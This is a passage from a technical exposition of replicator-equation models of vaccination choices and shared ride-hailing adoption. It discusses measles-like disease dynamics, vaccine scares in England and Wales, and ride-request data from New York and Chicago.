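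S is the fraction of people who are susceptible to the disease. Births and deaths both occur at rate μ, and unvaccinated newborns join the susceptible at rate μ(1−p). Infected people pass the disease on at rate βSI and recover at rate γ. Everyone who is neither susceptible nor infected is immune.

The term ωI − 1 does not contain p, so coverage affects the advantage of vaccinating only indirectly. A change in coverage alters the number of susceptible newborns, which alters how fast infection spreads, which then changes the advantage of vaccinating. This takes years because, with a life expectancy of 50 years, births replace only 2% of the population annually. A fall in coverage from 41% to zero therefore adds an extra 0.8% of the population to the susceptible each year.

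As a result, p alone no longer determines how p changes. If ω is 3,500 and coverage is 41%, coverage rises when 0.1% of people are infected and falls when 0.01% are. The population state now consists of S, I and p.

### Where coverage and infection settle

Chang and colleagues use values for a measles-like disease. An infection lasts 10 days, κ is 0.001 per day, and the basic reproduction number R₀ is 15, so one case would infect 15 others if everyone were susceptible. Without vaccination, these values lead to a state in which about one person in 1,950 is infected. In that state, vaccinating is worthwhile only if ω exceeds 1,950. If ω is lower, coverage falls to zero.

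If ω is higher, a mixed state exists. Coverage can stop changing only when ωI = 1, so infection settles at 1/ω. This level depends on how parents perceive the two risks and not on how contagious the disease is. A more contagious disease leads to higher coverage but, in the long run, to the same amount of infection. The stationary coverage, from the formula in the review *Statistical physics of vaccination* by Wang, Bauch and colleagues (2016), is

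p* = 1 − 1/R₀ − (1 + γ/μ)/ω

which is 0.933 − 1,819/ω for the values above.

Full vaccination is also stationary, because no parent declines the vaccine, so there is no refusal to copy. But once infection is gone, the advantage of vaccinating is −1 in units of the vaccine's perceived risk, so each parent would gain by declining. The state is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and coverage starts to fall as soon as a few parents decline.

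In a population with neither vaccination nor disease, the vaccine would bring only risk, so this state is a strict Nash equilibrium. It is still unstable, because a single infected person starts an epidemic, which changes the payoffs. It would be stable if payoffs depended on p alone.

### The limit on voluntary vaccination

To eliminate the disease, coverage must stay above 1 − 1/R₀, or 93.3%, so that each case infects fewer than one other person. The mixed state is always below this level. If parents thought the vaccine was ten times safer than they do now, ω would rise from 3,500 to 35,000 and stationary coverage from 41% to 88%, which is still too low. Above 93.3%, infection dwindles until it falls below 1/ω, and then parents begin to decline the vaccine.

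Bauch and Earn (2004) had reached a similar conclusion in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, using a game without copying. If enough people are already immune, even the slightest risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk from infection, so self-interest may prevent eradication.

Free riders, who rely on other people's immunity, gain nothing in the long run. In the mixed state the two options have equal payoffs, so parents who decline face a perceived risk as large as the vaccine's. Everyone would be just as well off if all parents vaccinated. The average payoff would be slightly higher if exactly 93.3% vaccinated and the disease were gone, since the remaining 6.7% would face no risk at all.

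If a payment or penalty gives vaccinating an extra benefit worth s times the vaccine's perceived risk, the advantage of vaccinating becomes ωI − 1 + s. When s is below 1, infection settles at (1−s)/ω instead of 1/ω. When s is above 1, full vaccination becomes a stable Nash equilibrium. Vaccination coverage falls again when the payments end, unless the disease has disappeared everywhere, whereas a temporary subsidy could establish stag hunting permanently.

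There is some direct evidence that high coverage discourages people from getting vaccinated. *Vaccinating against COVID-19* describes a 2019 experiment in which telling people that a very large share of the local population was vaccinated against influenza lowered their interest in the vaccine. They responded to reported coverage, whereas the parents in Bauch's model respond to infection.

### When coverage and disease come in waves

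When infection is below 1/ω, fewer parents vaccinate, and susceptible children accumulate until an outbreak begins. More parents then vaccinate their newborns, but this doesn't protect older children who are already susceptible. Infection therefore keeps rising until too few susceptible people remain to sustain the rise. It then drops far below 1/ω, and the cycle repeats.

Whether these waves fade depends on how strongly parents respond. Linearising the three equations around the mixed state shows that it is stable if

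(β/ω + μ)(γ + μ) > μκω p*(1−p*)

Faster copying raises the right side of the condition. A higher ω lowers the left side and, at moderate coverage, also raises the right side. The table applies the condition to Chang and colleagues' values.

| ω | Infected | Coverage | Small waves around this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051% | 0% | halve every 5 years |
| 2,500 | 0.040% | 21% | halve every 9 years |
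| 3,500 | 0.029% | 41% | halve every 220 years |
| 5,000 | 0.020% | 57% | double every 12 years |

At ω = 5,000, small waves are about three years apart and grow until the population settles into a permanent cycle. Chang and colleagues simulated the first three cases. Coverage fell to zero in the first and settled at the mixed state in the second. In the third, they report lasting cycles. In the linear calculation, small waves in that case eventually die out, but so slowly that they hardly differ from a lasting cycle.

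The delay causes the instability. If infection adjusted immediately to current coverage, the payoff advantage would decrease linearly with p. The mixed state would then be stable for every ω, as in the snowdrift game.

The cycle continues only if births supply new susceptible people. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, a 2026 paper, summarises a model in which infection always dies out eventually if nobody can be reinfected. People's responses to the epidemic can still cause waves of infection before then.

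### Long spells near full and zero coverage

When infection has almost vanished, ωI − 1 is close to −1, so the log-odds of vaccinating fall by κ, or 0.001, per day. If an outbreak has driven coverage up to 99.9%, coverage then takes 11.7 years to fall to the elimination threshold of 93.3%. If parents worked out the payoffs instead of copying each other, coverage would fall at the rate κp and reach the threshold in 68 days. Copying is slower because its rate includes the factor 1−p, which is small at first, when hardly anyone is declining the vaccine.

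The factor p has the same effect near zero. Without infection, coverage takes 6.6 years to fall from 10% to 1%. This drop barely changes the number of susceptible children, but it delays the recovery because parents have fewer vaccinators to copy. A severe outbreak can shorten the delay. With 1% of people infected and ω at 3,500, coverage climbs from 1% to 50% in 135 days.

Wang and colleagues describe similar spells in a related model, where fast copying produces very long gaps between epidemics and long periods with coverage above the elimination threshold. Infection never reaches zero in the equations, so it always returns. In a real population, it could die out by chance during such a spell and return only if someone brought it in from elsewhere.

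### Two vaccine scares in England and Wales

*Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) tests the model against coverage and case numbers from two vaccine scares in England and Wales. Media reports of alleged harm from the whole-cell vaccine against pertussis (whooping cough) began in 1974, and reports linking the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism began in 1998. Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025) report in *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* that pertussis coverage fell to 30% in 1978 and did not recover to 91% until 1992. MMR coverage declined much less.

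Both declines took four to five years to reach their lowest point, although the news spread through the national media at once. Copying could explain this, because refusal would have to pass from parent to parent. To test the idea, Bauch and Bhattacharyya first used the equation

dp/dt = κp(1−p)(L − w)

where L is the number of reported cases and w is the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to that of infection. (They call this quantity ω, but it is roughly the inverse of the ω in the 2005 model.) Nobody had measured w, so they assumed that it rose when the scare began and later returned to its old level. They tried five shapes for this curve, with three to five adjustable parameters each.

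They compared the full model with three alternatives: copying without any response to cases, a response to cases without copying, and a model with neither. Combining each of the four models with five curves gave 20 candidates, which they ranked by a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

Under the four simpler curves, the full model beat all three rivals in both scares. Under the most flexible curve, the model with neither copying nor a response to cases did better than the full model. With enough parameters, a curve can fit the fall and recovery of coverage without any theory of behaviour. In a second stage, infection came from an epidemic model instead of the case data. For MMR, the full model with the simplest curve then ranked first among 20 candidates.

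The full model also reproduced small rises and falls in coverage that followed outbreaks. Without copying, the model responded too quickly to each change in infection, and its coverage was too irregular. To check that their model could not fit just any data, Bauch and Bhattacharyya tested it on randomly generated data, which it fitted worse than the real MMR coverage. They still do not treat the ranking as proof that their model is right, because how perceived risk actually changed over time is unknown.

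As a harder test, they fitted the model to the early years of each scare and compared its predictions with what followed. For pertussis, the forecasts were poor until the data included the first large outbreak of the scare, in 1978. After that, the model predicted coverage and cases fairly well up to 1988, although nobody could have known in 1978 whether coverage had stopped falling. It predicted the first subsequent surge in coverage a year too early and overestimated the size of the surges. For MMR, useful forecasts began only in 2005, after coverage had clearly started to recover, and extended to 2009.

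The pertussis forecast is the best evidence here for the feedback between infection and vaccination. But it covers only one scare, and the forecasting test did not include the rival models, so it does not show that they would have done worse. The model also cannot predict when a scare will begin. The fits suggest that perceived vaccine risk rose about 27-fold in the pertussis scare and about fourfold in the MMR scare.

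### Norms, access and changing perceptions of risk

In Bauch's model, parents care about their neighbours' choices only as something to copy. *Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use* cites studies suggesting that vaccine refusal is a social norm and clusters by place, class and religion. Parents may follow what others do, or what others approve of, even when they know the risks.

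A simple way to include such pressure is to add a term n(2p−1) to the payoff advantage, so that parents gain by agreeing with the majority:

Δu = ωI − 1 + n(2p−1)

At full coverage without disease, this equals n − 1. If n is greater than 1, full vaccination is a stable Nash equilibrium, and voluntary vaccination can eliminate the disease. But when n is greater than 1 and ω = 3,500, the state in which nobody vaccinates is also stable. Strong norms therefore make the problem resemble a Stag Hunt. *Bounded rationality alters the dynamics of paediatric immunization acceptance* develops a more detailed model. In it, vaccinators and non-vaccinators can exert different amounts of pressure, and people's perceptions of risk follow prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under uncertainty.

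Some parents want the vaccine but cannot get it. Wang and colleagues note that lack of access remains an important reason for the burden of infectious disease in poor populations. The model can treat these parents as a separate group with coverage fixed at zero. With ω = 5,000 and 30% of children lacking access, total coverage in the mixed state stays at 57%, because 81% of the other parents vaccinate. Infection remains at 1/ω, but about 70% of it is now among the children without access. If half of the children lack access, all the other parents vaccinate, and infection settles above 1/ω.

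Unequal access also dampens the waves. At 81% coverage among those who can choose, p(1−p) is smaller than at 57%, and fewer parents can respond to an outbreak. In the example with 30% lacking access, the mixed state becomes stable. In simulations by Chang and colleagues where half of all vaccinations failed, the cycles at ω = 3,500 also gave way to a steady state.

Another simplification is that parents respond only to current infection, although they may also remember past outbreaks. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which coverage depends on remembered infection, with an average delay of four months, and never falls below 75%. Parents in this model do not copy one another, yet epidemics still occur about 12 years apart. Coverage peaks at 96% but averages less than 80%, so the disease persists. D'Onofrio, Manfredi and Salinelli (2007) show in *Bifurcation Thresholds in an SIR Model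 with Information-Dependent Vaccination* that the onset of such cycles depends on the shape of the function that links information to vaccination.

Longer memory can also make epidemics smaller. In the simulations of *Regret, uncertainty, and bounded rationality in norm-driven decisions*, epidemics were smaller when people remembered four past payoffs instead of one or two, and social norms reduced them further, even where average coverage hardly changed. This was probably because unprotected people were less clustered. Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012) found in *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior* that the reverse can happen when people copy their own contacts. Copying then creates clusters of unvaccinated people, where relatively large outbreaks are possible despite high overall coverage. Bauch's equations miss both effects because they assume that everyone mixes at random.

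The perceived risk of the vaccine may change too. Wang and colleagues discuss a version in which parents judge this risk by the total number of reported side effects, which grows with coverage. The equation becomes

dp/dt = κp(1−p)(h(I) − p)

where h(I) is the perceived risk of infection, measured in the same units. A new vaccine always gains users in this version, because few reports of harm exist at first. Voluntary vaccination can even eliminate the disease if parents fear its return enough to keep h(0) above the elimination threshold. Lasting waves occur only at intermediate speeds of copying, whereas in Bauch's model faster copying makes them more likely. *A geometric analysis of the impact of large but finite switching rates on vaccination evolutionary games*, a 2023 study of rapid switching, argues that fast changes of opinion deserve more attention in the age of social media.

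### When protection is incomplete

In Bauch's model, the vaccine gives perfect, lifelong protection. Fu and colleagues model a vaccine that only lowers the rate of infection, and people decide again whether to get it before each seasonal epidemic. Their model uses the Fermi rule and compares individual outcomes, but at the low sensitivity they chose, its results are close to those of the replicator equation.

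Such a vaccine can become more useful as more people take it. In one of their examples, each case initially infects 2.5 others and the vaccine lowers the infection rate by 40%. If nobody else is vaccinated, the epidemic is so large that the vaccine reduces a person's chance of infection only from 89% to 74%. If everybody else is vaccinated, it reduces the chance from 77% to 58%. If the vaccine costs 17% as much as an infection, the 15-point reduction is too small to justify the cost, but the 18-point reduction is large enough. Universal vaccination and universal refusal are then both stable.

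In this example, coverage collapses when the relative cost rises above about 18% and recovers only when the relative cost drops below about 15%. Fu and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the past, called hysteresis, may explain why pertussis coverage took so long to recover. Bauch and Bhattacharyya's model reproduces much of the recovery without two stable levels of coverage, so the slow recovery is not by itself evidence of hysteresis.

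Fu and colleagues also placed people on a grid, where they copied and infected only their neighbours. When 2% of them held a fixed belief that the vaccine was riskier, coverage collapsed at less than half the previous cost. When beliefs could spread along with behaviour, the population was less fragile than with fixed beliefs, but more fragile than with no such beliefs.

In *Imitation dynamics in vaccination under partial and temporary immune protection* (2026), Doutor, Castelhano and colleagues model immunity, from vaccination or infection, that fades or is only partial. If immunity fades, the disease can persist even when every newborn is vaccinated. Vaccinating may then still be worthwhile, so full coverage can be a stable Nash equilibrium. If immunity is partial, a state without vaccination can be stable alongside one with intermediate or full coverage, or alongside a recurring cycle.

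With lasting immunity, faster copying can turn regular cycles into chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until long-term prediction is impossible. In Doutor and colleagues' main example, the mixed state becomes unstable when their copying rate exceeds 0.22 per infectious period, and the movement is chaotic at 2.5. If immunity fades slightly and allows a few reinfections, the cycles at 2.5 are regular instead. The example assumes infections that last about a year and a life expectancy of 35 years, so these values do not describe any particular disease.

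## Shared rides in New York and Chicago

Apps such as Uber and Lyft have offered a choice between a single ride and a cheaper shared one. Someone who requests a shared ride agrees to travel with a stranger going the same way, if the company finds one. In *Incentive-driven transition to high ride-sharing adoption*, Storch, Timme and Schröder (2021) use the replicator equation to study this choice. They treat the riders to each destination as a group with its own adoption share p, the fraction who request a shared ride.

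### Why riders hope to be alone

The payoff advantage of a shared ride over a single one is

Δu = ε × (trip length) − ξ × (detour) − ζ × (distance ridden together)

Here ε is the discount per unit of distance, ξ is how much riders mind each extra unit of distance, and ζ is how much they mind each unit travelled with a stranger. The detour and the distance ridden together depend on where other people are going and what they request, so riders respond to the expected value of Δu.

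Companies often gave the discount even if they found no second passenger, so the best outcome was to request a shared ride and travel alone. One rider quoted by Storch and colleagues said this made them "feel like a genius". But as more people request shared rides, each of them is less likely to travel alone.

Suppose two riders are going to the same place, one unit of distance away, and one of them requests a shared ride with probability p. If the other also requests one, she gets the discount ε for certain and bears the inconvenience ζ of sharing with probability p, so the advantage of requesting is Δu(p) = ε − ζp. With ε = 0.2 and ζ = 0.3, this is 0.2 − 0.3p, which is one tenth of Hawk's advantage in the earlier example and also reaches zero at p = 2/3. At that point the discount exactly offsets the expected inconvenience, and riders are no better off than if they had all travelled alone.

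More requests also have a benefit. The company can choose among more possible pairs, so the detours for those it pairs become shorter.

### The simulated city

Storch and colleagues imagine a city with six streets leading out from the centre, each with one destination at distance 1 and another at distance 2. In each game, S riders leave the centre at about the same time for randomly chosen destinations. The company puts at most two requests in a car and picks the pairs that save the most driving, including the drive back. In this layout, it only pairs riders going to the same street or to neighbouring ones.

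Every group starts at 1% adoption, since an option that nobody uses cannot spread. For each destination, the computer simulates 100 games that include at least one shared request to that destination, and averages the payoff from requesting a shared ride. It then updates all 12 adoption shares and repeats this at least 20,000 times. The reported results are averages over the last 1,000 updates.

An update multiplies each group's share by the utility of a shared ride divided by the group's average utility. If u_single is the utility of a single ride, the new share is

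p × (u_single + Δu)/(u_single + pΔu)

Subtracting the old share p leaves (u_single + Δu) − (u_single + pΔu) = (1−p)Δu in the numerator, so the change per step is

p(1−p)Δu/(u_single + pΔu)

### What the step size changes

When u_single is much larger than Δu, the denominator is almost equal to u_single, so each step covers about 1/u_single of a time unit in the replicator equation. Without any approximation, each step multiplies the odds of adoption by 1 + Δu/u_single.

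Storch and colleagues set u_single to 4. At 1% adoption, a rider is very unlikely to be matched with another, so Δu is close to the full discount, which at ε = 0.2 is 0.4 for the outer destinations and 0.2 for the inner ones. The odds of adoption therefore grow by about 10% per step for the outer destinations and 5% for the inner ones. In some simulated cities with uneven demand, this faster early growth lets the outer destinations determine on which streets riders end up sharing.

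The choice of u_single does not affect the stationary states. As long as the denominator is positive, the change is zero only if p = 0, p = 1 or Δu = 0, and none of these conditions contains u_single. Simulations with a wide range of u_single values gave the same adoption shares and differed only in how long they took.

If u_single is too small, the step is too large, and the rule can still turn a positive share into a negative one. With ξ and ζ both at 0.3, for example, a rider to an outer destination who was certain to travel with someone going to the next outer destination would lose 0.51 on average, so this could happen if u_single were below 0.51.

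A large step can also overshoot. Near an interior stationary state p* where the advantage falls with slope −b, each step multiplies a small deviation by 1 − p*(1−p*)b/u_single. Suppose the advantage drops from 0.5 at 45% adoption to −0.5 at 55%, so that b = 10 and p* = 0.5. With u_single = 4 the multiplier is 0.375, and the share settles at 50%. With u_single = 1 it is −1.5, so each step moves the share to the other side of 50% and 1.5 times as far away. The state is still a Nash equilibrium and stable in continuous time, but the simulation would never settle there. Overshooting requires a steep drop in the advantage. With a straight-line advantage such as 0.2 − 0.3p, any u_single that keeps all utilities positive also prevents overshooting.

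### From two riders to thirty

With ε = 0.2 and ζ = ξ = 0.3, everybody requests a shared ride when there are only two riders. The company can pair them only half of the time, because they are often going in different directions. The expected inconvenience of detours and of riding with another passenger is 0.33 for an outer destination, less than the discount of 0.40, and 0.18 for an inner destination, less than the discount of 0.20.

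With four riders, everyone going to every second street requests a shared ride, and nobody going to the other three streets does. A rider going to a sharing street can be paired only with someone going to the same street, which happens at most 42% of the time and never involves a detour. If a rider going to one of the other streets requested a shared ride, the company would find a partner 59% of the time, always someone going to a neighbouring street and often with a detour. The expected drawbacks would then outweigh the discount, so nobody going to either kind of street gains by switching alone. Which streets share depends on chance. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking in ride-sharing adoption dynamics* (Wolf, Storch and colleagues, 2022) studies this process in a simpler model with destinations on a ring.

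When the number of riders rises to 12 and then 30, adoption falls on the sharing streets too. With this many riders, anyone who requests a shared ride will probably be matched with another rider. The number of requests levels off while the number of riders keeps growing, so the adoption share falls towards zero, even though higher demand makes rides easier to combine.

### The abrupt change at ε = ζ

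When demand is very high and everyone requests a shared ride, each rider travels the whole way with someone going to the same place, without detours. The advantage of sharing is then (ε − ζ) × (trip length), so everyone will keep sharing only if the discount (ε) outweighs the inconvenience of company (ζ).

A simplified case shows how sudden the change is. Suppose N riders are going to one destination and the company pairs them only with each other. If the number of requests is even, everyone who requested has company. If it is odd, one of them rides alone at the discounted price. The chance that a given request ends this way is

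(1 − (1−2p)^N)/(2Np)

In a mixed state, this chance must equal 1 − ε/ζ, the only value at which the discount exactly offsets the expected inconvenience. The table gives the resulting adoption shares.

| Discount relative to inconvenience, ε/ζ | 10 riders | 100 riders | 1,000 riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 15% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| above 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

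In the first row, about 1.4 people request a shared ride on average, however many are travelling. With 1,000 riders, increasing the discount from 99% of the inconvenience to just over 100% raises adoption from 5% to 100%. With 10 riders, the same increase has little effect on adoption.

Real riders differ in how much they mind company, and each type has its own threshold for sharing. In one simulation with a discount of ε = 0.2, the aversion to company, ζ, is 0.175 for a third of riders, 0.225 for another third and 0.275 for the rest. At high demand, only the first third share. If the discount rose to 0.23, the second third would also share. With many types, adoption across a city would rise in small steps as the discount grew, even though each type switches abruptly.

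Averages can mislead here as well. Storch and colleagues simulated 600 starting points in a city where the discount was on average 5% larger than the inconvenience. Fewer than 60% of riders shared regardless of demand, although the average seems to imply that everyone would share.

The threshold also depends on how the company forms pairs. If it combines requests in the order they arrive, whatever their direction, long detours remain even at high demand, and the company needs a larger discount to get everyone to share.

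### Ride requests in 2019

Storch and colleagues compared the model with records of more than 250 million ride requests in New York and 110 million in Chicago, all from 2019. They reported that under 18% of the New York requests were for shared rides. Demand was similarly high in the East Village, Crown Heights North and at JFK and LaGuardia airports, but sharing was fairly common in the two neighbourhoods and rare at the airports. About one in three requests was for a shared ride in Alphabet City, compared with one in nine around Times Square. In Chicago, the proportion reached two thirds in the Austin neighbourhood and was much lower at O'Hare airport.

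At starting points with little demand, shared requests rose in proportion to all requests, making up about 20% of them in New York and 40% in Chicago. At some busier starting points, shared requests continued to rise in proportion to demand, but at others they hardly grew, as the model predicts where the discount is too small. The 600 simulated starting points showed a similar pattern.

This resemblance is weak evidence for the model. The simulated groups all share when there are few riders, but in the real cities most people did not share even where demand was low. Storch and colleagues suggest that those who did not share strongly dislike company or never consider sharing. They had no separate measure of how much riders at each place minded company, so the model can be made to fit a low rate of sharing anywhere by setting ζ high. They think socio-economic differences shape the map more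 than the alternating pattern of their simulated city does. In Chicago, people in richer areas shared less, and someone who has just paid for a flight may not care about saving a few dollars. Such differences would produce the contrast between the East Village and the airports even if riders took no account of each other.

Comparing the same place at different levels of demand avoids some of these problems. New York's demand rises in the evening, but the share of shared rides varied by less than two percentage points on average between morning, midday and evening. Storch and colleagues took this as a sign that behaviour had settled. But such a small variation also fits poorly with the model, which predicts a lower share when demand rises at places where the number of shared requests has levelled off. Perhaps riders form one habit for the whole day.

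The New York figures may count mainly matched trips rather than all requests. According to the city taxi regulator's *Data Dictionary* (NYC TLC, 2025), the shared-ride flag for most companies marks only trips on which a second party was found, though Lyft's records also include unsuccessful requests. If the 2019 file used this flag, places where pairing often failed would appear to have few requests. That could explain why other researchers find higher shares for the same year. Chicago's data record whether the rider agreed to share, so the contrasts there do not have this problem.

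### A falling discount

Requests for shared rides in New York also fell steeply during 2019, which the averages don't show. Pandey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decline of Ride-Splitting*, found 1.55 million shared requests in one week of February and 0.55 million in the last week of December, a drop from about a third of all requests to 15%. Single rides stayed at a little over 3 million a week. Almost the entire decline was at Uber, whose average discount shrank by about a fifth over the year. Lyft and Via, a smaller rival, kept their discounts roughly constant, and demand for their shared rides hardly changed.

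The pattern was similar in Chicago. A Reuters analysis reported in Vice's *UberPool Fare Hikes Hit Low Income Neighborhoods in Chicago Hardest Analysis Shows* found that shared fares rose in 2019 while single fares did not, and that shared ridership fell. These changes support the model's prediction that the discount matters. The model also predicts that riders near their threshold will respond strongly to a modest cut in the discount. But prices changed throughout the year, so the decline doesn't show how fast riders adjust to a given payoff advantage, which a test of the replicator equation would have to measure.

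In January 2020 Chicago changed its tax on rides to increase the discount on shared ones. It had charged 72 cents on every trip, but the new tax on a weekday trip to or from downtown was $3.00 for a single ride and $1.25 for a shared one. Zheng, Meredith-Karam and colleagues, in *Impacts of congestion pricing on ride-hailing ridership*, compared downtown with nearby areas and estimated that the policy raised shared pickups by 16.4% and cut single ones by 11%.

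Shared pickups downtown still averaged 22% fewer after the change. The estimate is positive because shared pickups fell more, by about 30%, in the surrounding areas, so the tax slowed the decline downtown but didn't produce an increase. The moderate response fits a population with mixed preferences better than one in which everyone has the same threshold, although the data cover only two months before the pandemic.

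### Pooled rides after the pandemic

Companies suspended pooled rides in March 2020. Uber brought them back to New York in June 2022. Lyft followed in October but ended them again in spring 2023. By January 2024, about 3% of requests in the city were for shared rides.

The best evidence that riders who request shared rides hope to be alone comes from the routes where people still requested them. In 2023, Uber and Lyft matched no more than 10% of shared requests with a second party on any of the ten routes with the most such requests. Seven of those routes ended at an airport. From South Ozone Park, a neighbourhood next to JFK with many hotels, 27% of riders to the airport requested a shared ride, and fewer than 2% of those requesting one were matched. Pandey and colleagues suspect that these riders knew how unlikely a match was, though the records contain no direct information about motives.

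Uber had meanwhile changed the incentive. Riders now got a smaller discount in advance and up to 20% off if Uber found them a companion. For the two riders going to the same place, let ε₀ be the discount in advance and ε₁ the extra discount for a successful match. Then

Δu(p) = ε₀ + (ε₁ − ζ)p

If ε₁ is larger than ζ, riders prefer to have another passenger in the car, and the advantage of sharing, Δu, rises as more people adopt it. A pricing change that removes the reason to hope for an empty car can therefore turn the slope of Δu from negative to positive.

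Pandey and colleagues propose that pooled rides have two equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. When many people request them, the company can pair riders with short detours and afford good discounts, which attracts more requests. When few people do, riders are harder to pair well and discounts shrink. On this account, the pandemic pushed New York from the equilibrium with many requests to the one with few.

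To test whether more requests improve pairing, they used events at the Barclays Center, an arena in Brooklyn. Around events in 2019, shared requests rose by about 30 to 40 an hour, and the proportion that Uber and its rivals paired rose by nearly 3 percentage points. This supports one step in the argument, that more requests improve pairing. But in the model of Storch and colleagues, where riders get the discount whether or not they are paired, better pairing puts riders off sharing. Other data fit the two-equilibria account less well. Uber's shared requests in New York more than doubled between March and October 2023, yet the proportion it paired rose only from about 27% to 30%. Pandey and colleagues reply that even the higher number of requests may have been too small to reach the other equilibrium. Lower discounts could also explain the lack of recovery without a second equilibrium.

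The companies have since turned to services with fixed routes. In 2025 Uber introduced *Route Share*, which takes up to three passengers along busy commuter corridors for as little as half the price of an ordinary ride. Lyft started testing airport vans in Boston in April 2026 and brought them to LaGuardia that December, two years after Uber launched a similar service there. *Lyft's CEO thinks shared rides are 'a stupid idea.'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that David Risher still objects to pooled rides because of their detours. With fixed stops, another passenger's destination no longer lengthens the trip, so the detour term drops out of Δu. Passengers also pay the same fare whether the van is full or empty, so they can still hope for an empty one.

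## Shared rides on a ring of destinations

In the simulated city with six streets, a computer had to estimate every payoff, because the pairing of riders is too complicated for a formula. Wolf and colleagues simplify the city so that the case of two riders can be solved exactly. All riders leave the same centre at the same time, and their destinations lie on a circle around it, so every direct trip has the same length. Riders still get a discount for requesting a shared ride, but they now mind only detours, not company.

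The riders to each destination form a group. The angle φ identifies the destination, and p(φ,t) is the share of its riders who request a shared ride at time t. Each group follows its own replicator equation,

∂p(φ,t)/∂t = p(φ,t)(1−p(φ,t))Δu(φ,t)

where ∂/∂t is the rate of change over time at a fixed destination. The population state is now a whole curve, which gives the adoption share all the way round the circle.

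Let the radius be the unit of distance and the discount the unit of utility. The payoff advantage of requesting a shared ride is then

Δu(φ) = 1 − β × (expected detour)

Here β is how much riders mind a unit of detour, divided by the discount per unit of distance, so doubling the discount halves β. In the notation used for New York and Chicago, β is ξ/ε.

A shared car drives to one destination and then straight to the other. The rider who gets out first has no detour. Compared with a direct trip, the second rider travels an extra distance equal to the straight line between the two destinations, which is 2 sin(x/2) when they are an angle x apart. This is 0 for the same destination and 2 for opposite ones. The order makes no difference to the distance driven, so each rider has an even chance of getting out first. The company pairs riders even when they are going in opposite directions, because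 a shared round trip is never longer than two single ones.

Wolf and colleagues treat each game as a short time window within a day, during which many different people travel to the same destination and adjust their choices. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2012) derives the same equation from a learning rule that fits this setting. Each player keeps a running total of the payoff differences between two options and chooses the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−total)). The total is then the log-odds of choosing the first option, and it rises at the rate Δu, as in the replicator equation.

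### Groups that cannot move

According to Wolf and colleagues, the stationary states are those in which no group can do better by changing its decision alone. This is correct when every group mixes the two options, but a group that always or never requests shared rides stays that way whatever its payoffs are. For example, the state in which nobody requests a shared ride is stationary, even though a lone rider who requested one would get the discount with no risk of a detour.

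The simulations use 360 destinations, so there are 2³⁶⁰ stationary patterns in which every group is unanimous, but hardly any of them are Nash equilibria. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) note in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* that stable states are Nash equilibria for any number of groups, not only two.

The simulations keep every p between 0.001 and 0.999, so no group gets stuck at an option it would do better to give up. Wolf and colleagues introduced these limits because a group with p very close to 0 or 1 takes extremely long to move away. If Δu is 1, a group at 0.001 reaches 50% after 6.9 time units, while a group at one billionth would need 21.

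### Two riders and a uniform share

Suppose there are only two riders. One of them is going to φ and requests a shared ride. The other is equally likely to be going anywhere on the circle, and requests a shared ride with the probability p(φ′) that applies at their destination φ′. If both do, the first rider bears the detour of 2 sin(x/2) half of the time. The expected detour is therefore the average of p(φ′) sin(x/2) over the circle, and

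Δu(φ) = 1 − β × average of p(φ′) sin(x/2)

If every group has the same share p, only the average of sin(x/2) matters, which is 2/π. The payoff advantage is then 1 − 2βp/π at every destination, and it reaches zero at

p* = π/(2β)

The uniform share is below 1 only if β is greater than π/2 (about 1.57). With a smaller β, the discount outweighs the expected detour even when everybody shares, so everybody does. With β = 3, the uniform share is 0.524. Δu is then zero for every group, so nobody gains by switching and the state is a Nash equilibrium.

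If the share rises equally at every destination, Δu changes with slope −2β/π = −1/p*. Multiplying this slope by p*(1−p*) gives a rate of −(1−p*), so with β = 3 uniform deviations shrink at a rate of 0.476. If all riders belonged to one group, this would be enough to make the state stable.

### Waves around the circle

Other disturbances raise the share at some destinations and lower it at others. Let the share be p* + d cos(kφ), where d is small and k is the number of periods around the circle. With k = 1, one side of the circle has more sharers than before and the opposite side has fewer.

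To find the effect on payoffs, replace p(φ′) with the wave in the formula for Δu. By symmetry, the average at φ is d cos(kφ) times the average of cos(kx) sin(x/2). Writing this product as a difference of two sines and integrating over the circle gives

average of cos(kx) sin(x/2) = (1/π)[1/(2k+1) − 1/(2k−1)] = −2/(π(4k²−1))

This average is negative, so where the wave has raised adoption, the expected detour is shorter than before. With 2β/π = 1/p*, the payoff advantage becomes

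Δu(φ) = d cos(kφ)/(p*(4k²−1))

Multiplying by p*(1−p*) gives the growth rate of the wave:

(1−p*)/(4k²−1)

This agrees with the result in the appendix of Wolf and colleagues. For k = 0 it reduces to the rate −(1−p*) found above for uniform deviations. It is positive for every k ≥ 1, so the uniform state is unstable. With β = 3, the one-period wave grows at a rate of 0.159 and doubles every 4.4 time units. The two-period wave takes 22 units to double and the three-period wave takes 51, so the one-period wave soon dominates.

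This is the same instability as with the two groups in Hawk–Dove, but with many groups. Bauer and colleagues state that the general result behind it requires that a group's own share has no effect on its payoffs. This condition holds with two riders because people going to the same place cause each other no detour.

Under this condition, the growth rates of all possible disturbances must add up to zero. Here uniform deviations contribute −(1−p*). Each wave counts twice because it can start from two independent positions, and the sum of 2/(4k²−1) over all k ≥ 1 is 1, so the growing waves contribute +(1−p*) in total.

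Wolf and colleagues started a simulation with β = 3 exactly at the uniform state. The only disturbance came from the estimates of Δu, which the computer averages over 1,000 simulated rides per destination. The true value is zero, but the estimates are typically off by about 0.06. These small errors were enough to set off the wave. By the end of the run at 150 time units, riders going to one side of the circle always requested a shared ride and the rest never did.

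### An arc of sharers

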